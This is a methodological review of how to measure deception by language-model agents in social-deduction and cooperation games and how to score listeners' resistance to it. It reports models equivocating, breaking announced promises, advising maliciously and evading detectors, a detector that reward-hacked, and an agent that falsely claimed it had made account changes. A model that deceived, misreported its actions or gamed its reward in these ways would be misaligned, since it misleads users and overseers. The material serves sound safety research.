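Milkowski and Weninger instead used an outside labeller, Gemini, to sort deceptive statements by type. The statements came from 1,100 games of a text-based Among Us, each with four to eight players, all copies of Llama 3.2. Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads, made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, while the remaining 6% were missing or impossible to classify. A crew training against imposters like these would mostly face evasive answers and would very rarely have to detect an invented alibi.

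This deception didn't seem to help much either, since none of the three types reliably predicted which side won. All three were more frequent in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as imposters becoming more evasive under pressure. Game length could also explain the increase, because every ejection follows a meeting in which all the survivors speak, so games with more ejections would contain more statements of every type.

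The labels are doubtful. The paper's example of equivocation is a player who says it was near Storage but did not really see what happened, which an honest crewmate could also say. Concealment is hard to label because the labeller must know what the speaker left out. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, and the two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time. Two people who assigned labels at random in the proportions that Gemini found would agree about 84% of the time, so either the sample was unusual or the coders had quite different ideas of what counts as vague.

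For statements about events in the game, a team can avoid much of this trouble by checking the log. If Red claims to have been in the medical bay during the killing, a program can look up where Red was. Someone still has to extract the claim from Red's sentence, and checking the log won't catch a true statement that misleads. But the team can at least measure the share of checkable claims that are false without relying on anyone's impression of how the speaker sounded. It should measure this for the crew as well as the imposter, since the crewmates trained by Sarkar and colleagues also invented evidence.

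### Guessing roles from the transcript

Another option is to give the transcript to a model that didn't play and ask it who the deceivers were. If it often guesses wrong, the deceivers have presumably hidden themselves well. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) did this for 35 games of Mafia among copies of GPT-4o and 28 games among people. Each group had two mafia members, and GPT-4-Turbo had to name both after reading the conversation up to a certain day, with the roles of eliminated players removed.

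It named at least one of them correctly in 52% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 59% of the human ones, compared with 38% and 40% for random guessing. It named both in 8% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 13% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do.

The evidence for this is thin. The percentages come from 111 GPT-4o transcripts and 87 human ones, but these are successive portions of the same 63 games. Even if every portion were independent, a gap of six or seven points could easily arise by chance. On the fourth day the result went the other way, with success rates of 78% for GPT-4o and 62.5% for people, though few games lasted that long. GPT-4o also wrote about 110 words per message and people about six, a difference unrelated to deception. Kao and colleagues argue that length didn't overwhelm the guesser because its accuracy rose as it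 read more days, but that doesn't rule out length as a cause of the gap. The guesser also used votes and killings as evidence, so it wasn't judging speech alone.

The method has a more basic problem when used to judge a training run. An imposter that says nothing misleading, or nothing of substance, is hard to tell apart from a crew that does the same. The role-guesser's accuracy could therefore fall because the imposter had become very good at deception or because it had stopped deceiving.

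High classifier accuracy is also ambiguous. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 language models. A simple text classifier separated the wolves' side from everyone else with 86% accuracy. But a similar classifier separated honest players with special roles, such as the seer, from honest villagers with 90% accuracy. Players with different roles talk about different things, so a classifier can tell them apart without detecting deception.

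To reduce this problem, Cui and colleagues compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers. Five language models, each given a few labelled examples, then identified the speaker's side from a single statement 61% to 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. So wolves do talk somewhat differently, but it is much less clear how. By a count of emotional words, wolves spoke more emotionally than villagers, but almost the entire difference came from the word *tai* ("too"), as when a wolf called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". When the researchers removed that word from the list, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 on their scale. The emotional-word count also correlated only weakly (0.157) with human ratings of emotional emphasis.

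The human raters did find that wolves gave more disproportionate defensive explanations and made more effort to present themselves as trustworthy. The raters agreed closely with one another, which shows that they applied the rating scheme in the same way, but not that the scheme measures lying. Nobody checked whether any of the statements was false, and a speaker's role doesn't settle this, since a wolf can tell the truth and a villager can be wrong. Cui and colleagues therefore describe their results as differences in language between roles and warn against using them as a lie detector.

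### Measuring what listeners came to believe

Deception works by giving someone a false belief, so one can also measure the belief. Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) use the term "belief misalignment" for the gap between a listener's beliefs and the truth. In Among Us, the private surveys used for the speaking reward already record the numbers needed to calculate how much each of Red's messages widens that gap.

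This measure counts misleading truths, hints and vague remarks in proportion to the harm they do, and nobody has to classify them. It requires a known right answer and a listener the team can ask about its beliefs during the game. It also requires some evidence about the speaker, since an honest crewmate's mistaken accusation can move Yellow just as far from the truth. One could require that the speaker knew the truth and stood to gain from the listener's error, which is easy to establish for an imposter and rarely true of a crewmate.

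But the result depends on the listener as much as the deceiver. If Yellow has learned to ignore everybody, even a convincing lie won't affect it. Measuring the imposter's effect on the current crew therefore can't show whether it is still deceptive, because stronger resistance and weaker deception would both reduce that effect. A team can instead show the imposter's messages to a listener that doesn't change during training, such as a copy of the crewmate from before the run began. If the messages mislead that copy as much at the end of training as at the start, the imposter has probably not become weaker.

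Even then, one listener is a narrow test, because an imposter may learn tricks that work on the current crew but not on the old copy. It is better to use several unchanged listeners built from different models.

*WOLF* shows why the beliefs of different observers should be averaged separately. At the end of its games, villagers' average suspicion of werewolves was 46%, lower than their suspicion of the seer (54%) or the doctor (52%), who were both on the villagers' side. This suggests that the werewolves had misled the villagers rather well. However, the paper also reports that suspicion of werewolves, averaged over all observers, rose to 62% in the final rounds. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but the first is more relevant because the villagers were the ones being deceived.

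### Broken announcements

Deception is easier to recognise when an agent first announces what it will do, because the researcher can compare the announcement with the action. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models this way in six well-known games about cooperation. Every player announces an action in public and then chooses one in private. The paper counts a lie whenever agent $i$'s announcement, $a_i^{\text{pub}}$, differs from its action, $a_i^{\text{act}}$.

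The researchers also calculated what each agent could gain by lying if the others kept their word:

$$\Gamma_i=\max_{a_i}\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i}^{\text{pub}})-u_i(a^{\text{pub}}),$$

where $u_i$ is the agent's payoff and $a_{-i}^{\text{pub}}$ is what everyone else announced. For example, suppose three agents with 5 tokens each announce that they will put them all into a pot, which doubles and pays out equally. If everyone does so, each receives 10. An agent that keeps its tokens has those 5 plus a third of 20, or about 11.7, so $\Gamma_i$ is about 1.7. The group's total falls from 30 to 25, and the paper would class this lie as selfish.

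On average, the models broke their announced commitments in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with only two possible actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to profit by doing so. Their written reasoning usually showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise, so searching it for deceptive intentions would have missed most cases.

The 56.6% figure overstates the rate of deception that matters to a listener. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, and some models might never have made those promises themselves. The count also includes changes of plan that harmed nobody, or that helped the group but hurt the agent. The experiment tested one model at a time, so no other agent could believe the promise and suffer for it.

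Shi and colleagues' method of counting is still worth borrowing. They divide the number of lies of each type by the number of scenarios in which such a lie was possible. This matters because an imposter that lies in 40 of 100 games may have had a reason to lie in all 100 or in only 50. If the crew starts finishing its chores sooner and holds fewer meetings, the imposter will tell fewer lies simply because it has fewer chances to speak.

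### Readings from inside the model

If a team has access to the deceiver's network, it can look for deception there as well as in its words. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can record them for examples of honest and dishonest statements and train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell the two apart. If $h$ is the list of activations, the probe calculates

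$$P(\text{deceptive})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The probe can then score every statement in a game without asking the speaker or a judge.

Some evidence suggests that activations carry the relevant information. While Qwen3.6-27B played Four Bridges, Casey and colleagues steered it towards the activation pattern that earlier researchers had associated with honesty in that model. It deceived in 86% of runs without steering, and in 67%, 35%, 4% and 0% at four increasing steering strengths. The pattern came from scenarios in which the model reported on itself, so it evidently reflects something that also affects how the model treats other agents.

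A pattern that can be used to change a behaviour isn't necessarily a good measure of it. A probe could respond to a model's knowledge that it is the imposter, which stays the same whether or not the model is lying. Cui and colleagues found this problem in text classifiers, and the team could test for it in a similar way, by comparing the probe's scores for true and false statements by the same imposter. Training also changes the network, so a probe that worked at the start of a run may become inaccurate later, and the team would need to check it against fresh examples at several stages. If the team also uses a deception detector's output as a training signal, the agents may learn to evade the detector as well as to be honest.

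### Rates that depend on the set-up

Reported rates of deception vary so widely partly because the deceiver's behaviour depends on what all the agents have been told. Casey and colleagues repeated Four Bridges with only one addition to the instructions, which told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying who. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception fell from 90% to zero and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. The rate fell sharply in six of the eight models but remained high in Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.

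The type of deception changed too. The deception was mainly a false statement in only one of 392 runs under the original instructions, compared with 42 under the new ones. In 39 of those 42, the informed agent denied knowing anything when the others asked. A listener trained under the original instructions would mostly have met silence and bad suggestions, while one trained under the new instructions would have met fewer deceivers but more direct lies. Casey and colleagues also tried telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, which made much less difference even though it sounds like a more important change. Only Claude Opus 5's rate fell substantially, from 100% to 76%.

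Costa and Vicente saw a similar effect when they replaced their roughly 800-word instructions with a 12-word version. The rankings of models as deceivers under the two versions had a correlation of only 0.5, with an uncertainty of 0.2. A team that edits its prompts halfway through a run therefore cannot tell whether a change in the rate of deception comes from training or from the edit. It should give every saved version of the deceiver the same instructions and set of starting positions.

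The judge can also change the rate. Casey and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges favour their own writing and sometimes reverse a verdict when the answers are reordered. When Cui and colleagues reworded a rating scheme for a language model, between 8 and 53 of its 200 scores changed, depending on the trait it was rating.

The procedure in Four Bridges guards against some of these problems. Three judge models, from different families than the players, labelled the content of each message without knowing the speaker's role, which room was deadly or how the game ended. Fixed rules then combined the labels with the facts of the game to put each run in a category. In 346 of 392 runs, the category was the same whichever judge's labels were used. The human check is the weak part of the procedure, because people checked only 24 sampled runs and their agreement with the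 final categories averaged 85%.

Researchers must also choose whether to label what the deceiver wrote or what the listener received. The platform for Four Bridges cut off long messages without telling the sender, and some messages arrived after the game had moved on. This changed the classification of only 13 of 392 runs, but the received version is the right one to label in a test of resistance, because a listener can't resist a lie that never reached it.

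### How much could resistance have earned?

Once a team has a reasonable measure of deception, it can calculate how much of a rise in reward resistance could explain. Let $f$ be the share of games in which the late imposter tries to mislead the crew. Let $s$ be the share of those games in which the attempt costs the early crew a win it would otherwise have had. If the crew became perfectly resistant and nothing else changed, its win rate against that imposter could rise by at most

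$$f\times s.$$

Suppose the imposter deceives in 30% of games, and the deception costs the early crew the win in one of every five of those games. Resisting deception can then raise the crew's win rate by at most $0.3\times0.2=0.06$, or six percentage points. If the later crew's win rate against this same imposter is ten points higher than the early crew's, at least four of those points must come from something else, such as finishing chores faster or making better use of what crewmates see for themselves.

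The team can estimate $f$ from checked claims and labelled messages. Estimating $s$ takes more work because the team has to play the late imposter against the early crew, then replay the same games with the misleading messages removed or replaced by neutral ones. A rough estimate is often enough. If the imposter hardly ever deceives, or its lies would hardly ever have fooled the early crew, $f\times s$ is close to zero, and a rise in the crew's reward against that imposter can't be evidence of resistance.

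## Measuring the listener without rewarding blanket suspicion

Once researchers know that the imposter deceives often and well enough to make the early crew lose games, they can test the crew's listeners directly. The test must include honest messages as well as deceptive ones, because otherwise a listener that distrusts every message would get a perfect score.

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a listener tells lies from truth and how suspicious it is in general. It uses the hit rate $H$, which is the share of deceptive messages that the listener rejects, and the false-alarm rate $F$, which is the share of honest messages that it rejects. The theory assumes that each message leaves the listener with some amount of suspicion, and that the listener rejects the message if that amount passes a threshold. It also assumes that, over many messages, these amounts form two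 bell curves with the same spread, one for honest messages and one with a higher average for deceptive messages.

Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F).$$

The function $z$ converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A listener has a sensitivity of zero if it rejects honest and deceptive messages at the same rate, whether that rate is 10% or nearly 100%.

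The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages:

$$c=-\tfrac12\left[z(H)+z(F)\right].$$

A listener with a positive criterion is reluctant to reject messages, and one with a negative criterion rejects them readily.

Suppose 80% of a listener's training episodes are deceptive, and it earns one point for each correct judgement. Before training, it rejects 70% of deceptive messages and 20% of honest ones, so its average reward is $0.8\times0.70+0.2\times0.80=0.72$. After training, it rejects 95% of deceptive messages and 60% of honest ones, so its average reward rises to $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.40=0.84$.

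| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate $H$ | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate $F$ | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average reward, 80% deceptive | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy, 50% deceptive | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0.16 | −0.95 |

The listener has become much more suspicious but hardly any better at telling lies from truth. With agents that deceive half the time, it would now make more mistakes than before training.

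More suspicion was nevertheless the right response to this reward. Because 80% of the messages were deceptive, a listener that rejected every message without reading it would earn 0.80, more than the early listener's 0.72. At that rate of deception and a sensitivity of 1.37, the best criterion is about −1.01. The early listener could have earned 0.838 by adopting it, with no improvement in its judgement. The penalty for a false accusation, which sets the accusation threshold $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, also moves the criterion.

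Measuring a change in sensitivity takes many messages. With 100 deceptive and 100 honest messages at each stage, the margin of error for the change in this example would be about ±0.6. The team would need roughly 1,000 of each to reduce it to ±0.2.

The honest messages should also resemble the deceptive ones. If all the lies are accusations and all the honest messages are remarks about chores, a listener could achieve high sensitivity just by distrusting accusations. A fair test would include many true accusations. The early and late listeners should judge the same recorded messages.

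### A fraud detector and its honest cases

*Multi-Agent UPI Fraud Arena* (2026) describes Chakravyuh, a hackathon project about scams on UPI, India's instant-payment system. One language model learns to write scam messages and another learns to flag them. According to the team's own figures, the first version of the detector caught 100% of scams but flagged 36% of honest cases. The team attributed this to reward hacking and retrained the detector, which then caught 99.3% of scams and flagged 6.7% of honest cases.

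The project's page lists 175 test cases but not how many were honest. If the retrained detector's detection and false-alarm rates both come from those cases, 30 were honest. A detection rate of 99.3% means the detector missed one scam among 134 to 153, which leaves between 22 and 41 honest cases. In that range, a false-alarm rate of 6.7% is only possible with two false alarms among 30 honest cases.

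Two false alarms in 30 honest payments give a 95% interval of 1.8% to 21.3%, so the detector might flag anywhere from one honest payment in fifty to one in five. The first version's false-alarm rate of 36% is close to 11 in 30, but that would round to 37%, so the team may have tested that version on a slightly different set. The interval for 11 in 30 is 22% to 54%. The false-alarm rate almost certainly fell, but the exact figure is unreliable.

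It is harder to show that the detector became better at telling scams from honest messages. The first version caught every scam, and $z(1)$ is infinite, so its sensitivity can't be calculated directly. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of flagged cases and 1 to each total. With this adjustment, sensitivity rose from about 3.0 to 3.7, but the margin of error for that change is around 1.4. The first version might have caught almost as many scams with a higher threshold for flagging messages, so a higher threshold could explain some or all of the fall in false alarms.

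According to the project's script *Error analysis*, the team logged only overall results for the retrained detector, so it couldn't look up which honest cases the detector had flagged. The script also includes a plan to raise the number of honest cases above 150. If the detector flagged 10 of 150, the interval would narrow to between 3.7% and 11.8%.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Counting accepted and rejected messages ignores how sure the listener was. The counts can also mislead if the two bell curves have different spreads, because the calculated sensitivity then changes even when only the threshold moves. A team can avoid both problems by asking the listener how likely each message is to be deceptive, then calculating hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds and scoring the probabilities themselves.

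If $q$ is the probability that the listener gives, and $y$ is 1 for a deceptive message and 0 for an honest one, the Brier score is the average of

$$(q-y)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose two listeners both reject an honest message, but one gave a probability of 0.55 that it was deceptive and the other gave 0.95. Their Brier scores are about 0.30 and 0.90. Under the log score, which underlies the listening loss in Among Us, they would receive about 0.8 and 3.0. The log score has no upper limit, so a single confident error can dominate the average. This makes it useful when a confident mistake would have serious consequences, but the Brier score gives steadier results on a small test.

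A listener can do well on either score just by relying on how common deception is, as the listener in the worked example does. In a set with 80% deceptive messages, a listener that always answers 0.8 gets a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for one that always answers 0.5. The team should therefore report how much a listener improves on the best constant answer. A listener that scores 0.12 on this set has an error a quarter lower than that of the constant answer 0.8.

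The team can also use belief surveys like those in Among Us to score each message by how much it helped or harmed the listener. Suppose Yellow gives Red, the imposter, a probability of 0.4. If a lie from Red lowers this to 0.25, Yellow's log score worsens from 0.92 to 1.39, so the lie did 0.47 of harm. If an honest report from Purple instead raises it to 0.6, the score improves by 0.41. Averaging these changes separately for deceptive and honest messages would expose blanket suspicion, because a listener that ignored everyone would average near zero on both.

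### Training listeners to resist, to accept, or both

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared three ways of training each of three language models. They trained one copy of each model only on examples of resisting bad persuasion, another on examples of accepting good persuasion, and a third on an equal mix. They limited the training data so that copies with more examples available wouldn't have an advantage.

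The examples came from conversations in which Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B discussed trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the speaker wrote several alternative replies under different instructions, such as to argue logically, to appeal to emotion, to defer to the other agent or never to change its answer. The alternatives branched into a tree of possible conversations, and each reply $y$ received the score

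$$s(y)=\text{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'}s(y').$$

Here $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over the replies $y'$ that come directly after $y$. A reply therefore gets credit for its own answer and for every right answer further along its branches. The researchers paired alternative replies that gave different answers and trained the models to prefer the one with the higher score. The higher-scoring reply kept a correct answer in some pairs and gave up a wrong one in others.

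They then tested every copy on misinformation, on the "Are you sure?" challenge, and on new conversations in which half the suggestions were wrong and half correct. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Misinformation rate | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Correct when it should resist | Correct when it should accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
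| None | 60.8% | 73.1% → 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% → 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | **15.1%** | 43.9% → 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | **73.2% → 73.4%** | **80.4%** | **68.7%** |

The resist-only model gave the right answer in 32% of the mixed conversations, compared with 58% for the untrained model and 75% for the balanced one. The team would still have chosen it if they had tested only for misinformation. It did slightly worse than the untrained model even where it should have resisted, probably because some training runs taught it to refuse to answer.

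The accept-only model lost fewer points than the untrained model when asked "Are you sure?", although it was far easier to misinform. The question doesn't suggest another answer, so a model that has learned to adopt other agents' answers has nothing to adopt. On its own, the question is therefore a poor test of resistance to deception.

The results for the mixed conversations allow a rough estimate of sensitivity. If a correct answer counts as a correct judgement, $H$ is the accuracy when the model should resist, and $F$ is one minus the accuracy when it should accept.

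| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.26 | −0.38 | 0.41 |
| Accept only | −0.49 | −0.41 | 0.21 |
| Resist only | −0.38 | −0.74 | −1.08 |
| Balanced | **0.31** | **0.56** | **1.34** |

A refusal or an unrelated wrong answer counts against the model in both halves of the test, so these estimates are too low, which helps explain the negative values. But balanced training raised sensitivity in all three models, while resist-only training raised it in none. Resist-only training made Mistral-7B, the closest match to the worked example, much more suspicious but no more discerning. Its criterion moved from 0.53 to −0.57, and its sensitivity slipped from −0.26 to −0.38.

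Balanced training made the smaller models worse in some ways. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on trivia questions before any challenge fell from 61.6% to 54.7%. Mistral-7B's average misinformation rate fell only from 44.0% to 41.8%, and its rate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 31% to 55%. Llama-3.1-8B also became easier to misinform on that set.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether Llama-3.1-8B, after balanced training, would change its answer, using the probabilities it gave its own answer and the proposed one. Adding measures of how confident each speaker sounded hardly helped. The model had therefore learned to compare the answers with what it already knew, which works well for trivia. In Among Us, Yellow has no prior knowledge of whether Blue left the room. If Yellow didn't see what happened, it has to judge the speakers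 and how their stories fit together, and this experiment doesn't show that balanced training teaches this.

### Balanced listeners in a team

The researchers also paired the 70B model with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and had them discuss trivia questions. Each model answered independently, then the one that had gone first read the other's answer and replied. With two untrained models, the team's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the stronger model went first, and so faced persuasion first, than when the weaker model did. This difference was 82% of the initial gap between the two models, so the weaker model had brought the stronger one most of the way down to its own level.

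Balanced training of the stronger model reduced that loss to 2.1 points and raised the team's average accuracy over both orders from 71.7% to about 74%. Resist-only training made the stronger model a worse teammate than the untrained one, because it disagreed with everything and sometimes wouldn't answer.

The benefit carried over to questions that require several steps of common-sense reasoning. The untrained team got 78.5% right when the weaker model went first and 73.2% when the stronger one did. Balanced training removed the disadvantage of putting the stronger model first, raising that score to 78.5%, but it didn't improve the other order, which scored 77.7%.

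The weaker model's errors in these teams were not attempts to deceive, and it had no hidden incentive to favor the wrong answer. The results show that a listener can learn to handle a teammate that is often mistaken, which is easier than handling one that chooses its errors to mislead.

### Advisers with hidden aims

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models as agents on tasks with real hazards, such as finding a safe download among websites carrying viruses, choosing the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, and picking the code change that repairs a security flaw. At every step, GPT-5 sent the agent a suggestion as an outside adviser. The researchers gave GPT-5 the right solution and told it either to help the agent or to mislead it, without telling the agent which.

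Without advice, the agents succeeded in about 71% of tasks on average. With a benevolent adviser they succeeded in 91%, and with a malicious one in about 31%. Agents that did well alone weren't reliably better at resisting bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell by 75 percentage points on the website tasks and by only 10 on the coding tasks, so a single score for each model would hide large differences between tasks. There were only four website tasks and ten of each other type, so these individual figures are very uncertain.

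An agent that ignored all advice would succeed in about 71% of tasks. If a share $p$ of advisers are benevolent, agents that respond to advice as these did would succeed in about $31+60p$ per cent. They would do better to ignore all advice if fewer than two thirds of their advisers were benevolent. In a training run with only malicious advisers, an agent could raise its success rate from 31% to 71% by learning to ignore everyone. This would look like resistance to deception, but the agent would lose the 20 points that good advice adds.

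Robinson and colleagues also asked the agents to rate the suggested action on a scale from −1 (works completely against the task) to 1 (the best possible step). On average, every model rated malicious suggestions below zero and benevolent ones above it. Many agents had followed bad advice when nobody asked them to rate it, even though they could often recognise it when asked. A test that only collects stated beliefs could therefore overestimate resistance, so the team should also record what the listener does.

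The researchers used these ratings to build a "vigilance harness", which updates an estimate of the adviser's usefulness after each suggestion and weighs it against the agent's ability to do the task alone. With the harness, agents given malicious advice performed closer to their level without advice, and agents given good advice kept most of their gains. But each adviser in the experiment was consistently helpful or consistently harmful. Such a system would have much more trouble with an imposter that built trust with true statements before telling one important lie.

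### Correction and pressure

Basta and colleagues applied signal detection theory to a related problem, in which a user who may or may not be right disagrees with an agent. They asked each of seven models every question several times and kept only the questions that the model answered consistently. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user applied the same kinds of pressure in both cases, including plain disagreement, claimed expertise, repetition and citations that the model couldn't look up.

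They count a hit when the model concedes to a user who is right and a false alarm when it concedes to one who is wrong. Counting rejected lies as hits instead would give the same sensitivity but flip the sign of the criterion, so a negative criterion in their results means that the model concedes readily.

Citations made five of the seven models more likely to concede and four worse at telling good corrections from bad ones. Stronger wording had little effect. Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. The researchers also told the models to change an answer only if a fresh check or verifiable evidence supported the change. This instruction mainly changed how readily the models conceded and improved discrimination in only one. A team that measured only how often a model abandoned correct answers might have mistaken the instruction's effect for better judgement.

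High sensitivity in this set-up doesn't prove that a model evaluates the user's message. The two sets contain different questions, and a model is probably less sure of the ones it gets wrong, so it might concede more often on those whatever the user says. Basta and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also included a neutral request to double-check, which shows how often answers change without any argument.

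In a second study, the models acted as customer-support agents that could change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never broke this rule under pressure, including some that readily abandoned correct answers in the first study. The agents had an explicit rule and a reliable record to check, which trivia doesn't provide. Ministral 3B broke the rule mainly when users claimed authority, and Ministral 8B told users it had made changes when it hadn't. An equivalent check for a crew in Among Us would compare what Yellow says in the discussion with how it votes.

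### What one deceiver costs a whole system

A listener's sensitivity doesn't show how much damage its mistakes do to a group. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) measured this damage in a mixture of agents, a system in which several language models pass their answers through layers to a final model that combines them. The system tested had three models in the first layer, three in the second and one at the end.

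On a benchmark of 805 general questions, a judge model preferred the system's answers to those of a version of GPT-4 in 49.2% of comparisons, after adjusting for answer length. One deceptive agent among the seven lowered this to 37.9%, which eliminated the benefit of using several models.

The worst result came from a reading test in which the final model couldn't see the passage and had to rely on other agents that each saw only part of it. When all the agents were honest, the system answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. When one agent in the second layer argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, accuracy fell to 44.3%. The final model scored 37.9% without the passage or any help, so listening to the other agents, including the deceptive one, was still slightly better than ignoring them all.

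Wolf and colleagues also calculated a corruption rate and a recovery rate. The corruption rate is the share of questions that the final model would have answered correctly alone but got wrong after reading the others' replies. The recovery rate is the share that it would have got wrong alone but answered correctly after reading them. A final model that ignored everyone would have a perfect corruption rate of zero, but its recovery rate would also be zero.

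These system-level figures depend on much more than the listener. Larger final models were more robust, although the difference between 70 and 405 billion parameters was small. Three deceptive agents did more harm in the first layer than in the second, where they read the honest agents' replies and then wrote less misleading answers. When the researchers had the deceivers ignore those replies, they did more harm in the second layer. A team that compares the damage before and after training should therefore keep the deceivers' positions and information the same.

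## Changing one condition at a time

A listener can reject most lies and accept most honest messages without judging them the way its designers hope. Suppose Yellow correctly rejects Red's story about Blue. Yellow may have noticed that the story contradicts Purple's report, remembered that Red lied in an earlier discussion, or learned to distrust whoever speaks first. If Red usually speaks first, all three habits could produce the same score. Researchers can test for the third habit by replaying the discussion with Red speaking last. Only a listener that distrusts first speakers should then vote differently.

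A test like this changes one feature and keeps the listener's weights fixed. It is useful only if two explanations of the original score predict different results. Researchers should write down the predictions beforehand, because any result is easy to explain afterwards.

### When the reliable peer becomes unreliable

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) ran two such tests on language models they had trained to answer questions with help from two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. Before each question, the model saw five earlier questions and each peer's answers, but not which answers were correct. It then saw the peers' answers to the current question and, in one version, their reasoning too. Training rewarded it for a correct final answer. The researchers prepared the peers' responses in advance, so this was not co-training, but they fully controlled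 each peer's reliability.

The training looked successful. On Math500, a set of math problems, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 86.5% when it could see the peers' reasoning. Training without peers brought the same model to only 64.9%.

The model might have used the peers' records to decide whom to trust, compared their current answers, or solved the problems itself. These explanations predict different results in two tests. In the swap test, the peer with the good record gives a wrong answer and the peer with the bad record gives the right one. In the all-wrong test, both peers give wrong answers.

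| What the model does | Usual test | Reliability swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the peer with the better record | High | Near zero | Near zero |
| Picks the better of the two current answers | High | High | Near zero |
| Solves the problem and ignores the peers | About 65% | About 65% | About 65% |

Zhou and colleagues tested two models on Math500 and on LiveCode, a set of programming questions.

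| Model and task | What peers show | Usual test | Reliability swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, Math500 | Reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, Math500 | Answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Math500 | Reasoning | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Math500 | Answers only | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, LiveCode | Reasoning | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
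| Qwen 2.5-3B, LiveCode | Answers only | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, LiveCode | Reasoning | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, LiveCode | Answers only | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |

When the models could read the peers' reasoning, swapping the peers' reliability changed accuracy by an average of only one point, so the models made little use of the track record. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell by 38 to 64 points. With two wrong peers, Qwen scored 48.7% on Math500, below the 64.9% it reached when it trained and worked alone. When the models saw only the peers' answers, they nearly always adopted one of the two, even if both were wrong.

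The three scores also give a rough estimate of how often the model used each method. Suppose it solves a share $s$ of the problems itself whatever the peers say, follows the better record on a share $h$, and otherwise picks one of the two answers, correctly with probability $c$. Its accuracy in the usual, swapped and all-wrong tests is then

$$S=s+h+(1-s-h)c,\qquad F=s+(1-s-h)c,\qquad W=s.$$

The drop under the swap, $S-F$, therefore equals $h$. For Qwen on Math500, this gives $s=0.49$, $h=0.05$ and $c\approx0.71$ with reasoning, and $s=0.05$, $h=0.11$ and $c\approx0.68$ with answers only. These values of $h$ mean that the record determined perhaps one answer in ten or twenty.

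These estimates come from very few questions. Zhou and colleagues don't state the size of the two test sets, but every LiveCode percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 74. The Math500 percentages fit a set of 37, allowing for small rounding errors. They would also fit 74, but only if every count were even, so 37 is much more likely. Assuming 37 questions, these are the numbers of correct answers for Qwen on Math500, with 95% intervals.

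| What peers show | Usual test | Reliability swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 32 (72–94%) | 30 (66–91%) | 18 (33–64%) |
| Answers only | 27 (57–85%) | 23 (46–76%) | 2 (1.5–18%) |

The drop from 86.5% to 81.1% is only two questions and could easily be chance. The losses of 14 and 25 questions when both peers were wrong are far too large to be chance. The conclusion about track records is based on the four settings with reasoning, taken together, because none of them showed a large drop under the swap.

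### Judging an argument or its style

Zhou and colleagues interpret the stable scores under the swap as a sign that the models relied on superficial cues in the current answers, but the swap alone can't show this. A listener that read both arguments carefully and chose the sound one would score equally well after the swap, and a designer who wants deception resistance would want a listener to do exactly that.

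The all-wrong test is evidence that the model did not check solutions carefully, since a model that verified each one should often have noticed that both were faulty. But on every training question, one of the two peers was right, so the model had no reason to learn to reject both. It could be good at choosing the better of two arguments and still fail when both are bad. In Among Us, Yellow would have the same weakness if it had learned that one of two accusers always tells the truth.

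Whether the model chose on substance or style depends on how the right and wrong arguments differed. For open-ended questions, the researchers collected correct and incorrect solutions that language models produced on their own. The incorrect ones may have been longer or more muddled, and a model could learn to recognise these differences without following the mathematics.

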